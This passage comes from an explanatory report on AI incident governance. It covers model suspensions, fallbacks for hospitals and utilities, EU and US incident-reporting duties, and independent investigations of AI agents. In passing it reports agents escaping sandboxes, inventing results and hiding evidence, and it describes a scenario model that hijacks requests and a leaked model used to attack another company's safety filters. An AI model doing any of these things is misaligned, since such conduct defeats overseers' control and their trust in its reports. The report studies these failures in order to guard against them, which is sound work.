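McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal after the 19-day suspension. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services took longer to restore. Subscribers could initially spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and Anthropic planned to charge separately for it after 7 July. Android Authority (2026) reports that the company extended subscribers' access to 12 July after a backlash. Restricting subscribers'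 access was a commercial decision rather than a safety measure, but it had a similar practical effect on customers who had built products on the model.

### Fallbacks for hospitals and utilities

Anthropic's other models stayed online during the suspension, so many customers could switch to one of them. Switching is harder when an organisation has rebuilt its work around a particular model. Suppose a hospital receives 600 referral letters a day. With a model's help, its staff can sort 800, but without it they can sort only 200. A 19-day withdrawal would leave a backlog of

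(600 − 200) × 19 = 7,600 letters.

Once the model returned, the hospital could clear only 200 extra letters a day, so it would need another 38 days to catch up. Some urgent cases might wait for weeks.

A fallback is the procedure or system that takes over when an AI system fails or its developer withdraws it. It could be an earlier model, ordinary software or people. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on a fallback in advance and write it into their contracts. Developers should also keep a list of safety-critical customers to contact first.

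Earlier versions of a faulty model are the obvious fallback, but they may have the same fault. In the scenario, the company shuts down the model that hijacked requests and refuses to bring back earlier versions until it has checked them for the same behaviour. Even a milder correction can break a customer's software. If a developer halves the length of text that a model accepts, a program that sends longer documents will stop working. The customer can find out in advance whether its software would break by switching the model off for a day and using the fallback.

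Keeping the model on for hospitals and utilities avoids some of this harm, but it makes their accounts targets. Mandiant found that attackers already steal companies' access to models. Contracts that penalise a developer for every hour of downtime can discourage it from shutting a model down, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies. They also acknowledge that in some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, limiting the use of AI may be safer than relying on a fallback.

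### Copies and competitors

None of the five corrections works reliably once people have their own copies of a model. In another of the paper's scenarios, a company's model leaks, and people use it to devise attacks on the filters of a more capable model from a second company. The second company cannot recall the leaked model, so it withdraws its own. It considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

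Cloud companies could help with some openly available models, because most large deployments run on rented computers. A cloud company could identify a customer running a harmful service and shut the service down, but it could do nothing about a small model on the attacker's own machine.

Competition weakens a developer's incentive to withdraw a model, even one it fully controls. A developer that withdraws a model loses revenue and may permanently lose customers to a less cautious rival. It may also argue, as Anthropic did about Fable 5, that other companies' models have the same ability. That argument can be true, but any developer can use it as an excuse.

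O'Brien and colleagues suggest several remedies, including legal liability for companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous model promptly. Developers could also pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, and compensate a member that has to withdraw a model. A developers' club would need rules to stop members from claiming for withdrawals they would have made anyway.

In June 2026, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, began drafting a common severity scale for methods of bypassing AI safeguards. Anthropic proposed scoring each method on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If companies and governments agreed on the scores, a shared scale would make it harder for a company to ignore a severe case or for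 a government to overreact to a minor one.

### Legal duties to report incidents

A company's own monitoring gives others no warning unless the company shares what it finds. As of December 2026, whether a company must report an AI incident depends on where the harm occurs and what role the company plays.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives 15 days as the longest limit for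 a first report. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrections. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers can send an incomplete first report because they only have to report what they know.

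The Act's other duty, to report serious incidents, falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, which will include safety components in infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives deadlines of two days for infrastructure disruption, ten if a death may have occurred, and 15 for most other incidents. It is unclear whether this duty already applies. In 2026, the EU postponed its main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, and Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed duties. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the new dates apply only to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and the reporting duty is in another part of the Act. But those sections also define which systems are high-risk, so even if the duty is already in force, it might cover few systems.

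California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

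| Duty | Who reports | Time limit | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | In force |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Unclear |
| California | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Not yet in force |

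### What falls between the duties

Suppose the water utility in the opening example were in the EU. Its assistant came from one company and its alarm filter from another, and the assistant probably ran on a third company's language model. After the burst main, the utility would report the lost water supply to its usual regulator. The draft guidance that Latham & Watkins describe would leave most such incidents to existing infrastructure rules, even those involving high-risk AI. The utility's report might therefore never reach anyone who studies AI failures.

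The model's developer might never hear about the incident. Under the code, signatories should watch the news and incident databases and give customers a way to report problems, but this helps only if someone suspects the model. The assistant's supplier could truthfully say its product had followed the site's documents. The town also got its water back after the repair, so the disruption might not count as "irreversible".

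No single report would explain the failure. An investigator would need the document's history from the utility, the retrieval records from the assistant's supplier, the sorting rule from the filter's supplier and the model's version from its developer. If each of the four independently recognised its part in half of such cases, all four accounts would exist in only one case in 16. Even then, none of the duties above requires anyone to combine the accounts.

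The EU's 2026 changes simplify supervision mainly when the same company develops both an AI system and its underlying model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office now has sole authority over these systems. This does not apply if a separate company builds the assistant, as in the invented case.

California's law leaves a different gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An accident in which three ordinary products interrupt a town's water for a night would probably meet neither definition. The utility could still report it voluntarily, because the law lets members of the public submit reports.

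### Independent investigations

On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies record incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 such incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including escapes from sandboxes, invented results and attempts to hide evidence.

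METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the company's planned remedy would remove those causes. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also train a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing a shorter account first.

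The August inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was much smaller. According to the investigators' statement, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days and mostly studied events between 7 and 13 July. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation.

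A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for allowing an independent inquiry. The commenter praised the investigators but wanted such inquiries to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. If companies did not offer this voluntarily, the commenter wanted them to be legally required to cooperate. In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), Congress asked OpenAI whether it had withheld information from the inquiry.

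The objection is strong on public trust. An investigator who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful, and readers cannot check what lies outside the agreed scope. But a voluntary inquiry was available within weeks, while a law takes much longer. In September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) considered federal AI safety legislation very unlikely before the November election.

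Broad access also creates a security risk, since anyone who can run unreleased models and search training data becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Investigators could reduce this risk by working on an AI company's premises, as they did at OpenAI, but then they would depend on its equipment and goodwill.

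METR also asks mainly why a model misbehaved. By Leveson's reasoning, investigators should examine just as closely why the company's staff and procedures let the misbehavior continue. OpenAI's staff, for example, had let the evaluation continue after a security alert weeks before the break-in. An inquiry that ignores such decisions may find a fault in training but miss the easier remedy.

When several organisations' systems cause harm together, investigators need more than access to one company's models and staff. After the US ground stop in November, the government got into a dispute with its own contractor over the network's logs. An outside researcher would be in a weaker position, with no contract and perhaps four companies to persuade.
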